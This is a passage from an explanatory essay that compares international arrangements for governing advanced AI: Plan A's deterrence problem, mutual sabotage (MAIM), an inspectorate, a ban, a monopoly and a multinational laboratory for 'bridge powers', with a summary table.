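The plan also depends on each country being willing to destroy the other's computers if the other cheats. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why this matters. Under the plan, the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (365 ÷ 25) and less than a day in 2040 (365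 ÷ 625). A country that cheated could also use all the published methods that the consortium had forbidden.

The victims might therefore have only days or hours to detect the cheating and destroy the data centres. Forethought worries most that they would choose not to attack. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in a nuclear stand-off could, under Plan A, stop a country from punishing a cheat. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own, and probably much of its economy as well, because each country would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding.

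China might even fall further behind by punishing the United States. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Both keep older chips in storage, safe from attack, and the United States has ten times as many. If each side destroyed the other's unprotected chips, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

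Forethought suggests the reverse of Plan A: stop adding chips, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If this turned out to be a mistake, governments could build more data centres, whereas they would hate to demolish existing ones. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought is still sympathetic to Plan A overall, partly because large amounts of compute would let developers use AI whose reasoning people can read. An authority could use either approach.

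### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, needs no treaty. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects. They might secretly spoil its training runs, attack its networks or, as a last resort, fire missiles at its data centres. If every country expected this, none would try to gain such a lead. Supporters of MAIM think it already describes the situation of the major AI powers.

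Mutual deterrence is the only option that works without the consent of the country it restrains. It might also slow AI down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that in a race each side tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up, whereas under mutual deterrence both slow down.

MAIM borrows its name from mutual assured destruction, but the comparison is shaky. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack. A country gains from striking only if victory is worth more than

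(I + (1 − p) × D) ÷ p.

Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit by launching a strike and another 100 from retaliation if the strike fails. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, it is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than about 12. If the chance is only 10%, because the enemy has hidden its missiles in submarines, victory has to be worth more than 910. Secure weapons therefore keep the peace by making it safe for both sides to wait.

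*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a country with obedient AGI would dominate its rivals so completely that they couldn't strike back, and that AGI that didn't obey would ruin everyone. Under those assumptions, rivals in a race to AGI can't safely wait for a project to succeed. They have to sabotage it earlier, when nobody outside the project can be sure how close it is. A nervous government might attack a project that was years from success, or one that was never meant to give anyone a decisive lead.

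*Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM becomes more dangerous as countries get better at protecting their projects. If cyberattacks and secret sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites two further critiques: a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack, and an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

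Plan A is meant to avoid part of this problem by having countries agree to put their data centres where rivals could reach them, whereas under MAIM alone countries have a strong incentive to build them underground.

Supporters of a monopoly can also argue that sabotage works better with an authority. Members would know exactly which projects were forbidden, and inspectors could show that a suspicious site was harmless before anyone attacked it. MAIM also doesn't help much against small projects, because missiles that could stop a huge training run can't stop one that needs only 150 chips in an unknown office building.

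### A laboratory for the countries in between

A joint laboratory without exclusive rights is the mildest of the five options. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025, hosted by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative) proposes one for "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing power but can't keep up on their own with the United States and China. Buying foreign AI makes these countries dependent on suppliers who could cut them off, but without it their economies and armies may fall behind.

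The laboratory would have a few main sites, shared funding and managers who could act without every member's agreement. Its members would share or license its models, and companies elsewhere would carry on as before. Abecassis and colleagues think the bridge powers could afford it. They project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost about $21 billion. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

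Both estimates look optimistic. The projected training cost is far below MacAskill's $1 trillion, and Abecassis and colleagues mention much higher forecasts. The count of researchers includes people who have moved to the United States, so the laboratory would have to persuade many of them to leave. The European Union planned to have five large data centres by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. The total of at least 500,000 chips is about 2.5% of the number of H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, although newer chips would be more powerful. The bridge powers would also still buy most of those chips from American companies.

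The laboratory's advantage over a monopoly is that a few willing countries could start it immediately. Even if it never reached the frontier, they would have trained more researchers and built data centres they could use for other things. The laboratory might also give them more influence over any later treaty, including one to create an authority.

But it would do little to reduce the dangers that make people want a monopoly, and could make them worse by adding another developer. In the earlier example of five companies, a sixth developer with the same record would raise the yearly chance that at least one loses control of a model from 9.6% to 11.4%. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible laboratory would attract the best researchers and thereby push its competitors to be more careful. That could happen, but a laboratory trying to catch up would also be under pressure to cut corners.

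### Which risks favour which arrangement

An inspectorate is the best choice if dangerous abilities appear gradually, tests catch most of them in time, and the world could recover from the ones they miss. It interferes least with useful AI, and governments could strengthen it after a warning. If a single mistake could be fatal, an inspectorate is no longer enough, and the choice is between a ban and a monopoly. The ban is better if even a careful laboratory would probably fail. The monopoly is better if careful work can make advanced AI safe and the world needs that work done before a ban would break down.

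People who fear human tyranny more than disobedient AI have good reason to prefer Plan A to either, if they also believe that governments would destroy a cheat's data centres and that defences against misuse would improve faster than published methods spread. The bridge-power laboratory suits people with the more ordinary worry that AI will be reasonably safe but owned by two countries. MAIM is the best choice only if no treaty is possible and the main danger is that one country will suddenly become dominant through a project large enough for others to detect and fragile enough for them to stop.

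| Arrangement | Who holds the most dangerous AI | If one party cheats | If the institution fails | Sovereignty given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | The authority | Members must find and stop a rival project, or respond to a seized site | One organisation may lose control of the world's strongest AI or misuse it | The right to build dangerous AI, and control over access to it |
| Inspectorate | Companies and states | Inspectors report it, and others may withhold chips | The race continues much as it does today | Some: foreign inspectors enter data centres |
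| Ban | Nobody, if it works | Sanctions first, then sabotage or bombing | Countries race with the chips they still have | The right to build it, and some freedom of research |
| Plan A | Dozens of companies at a similar level | Its rival destroys its data centres, if it is willing to | A much faster race with more competitors | Secret research, and the ability to protect data centres |
| MAIM | Several states, none with a decisive lead | There are no rules, but rivals may sabotage a project that gets too far ahead | A war, or one country's dominance | None by treaty, though rivals limit what each country can build |
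| Joint laboratory | Existing developers, and perhaps the members | A member may take shared secrets or stop paying | Members depend on foreign AI again | Little: money and some control over shared research |
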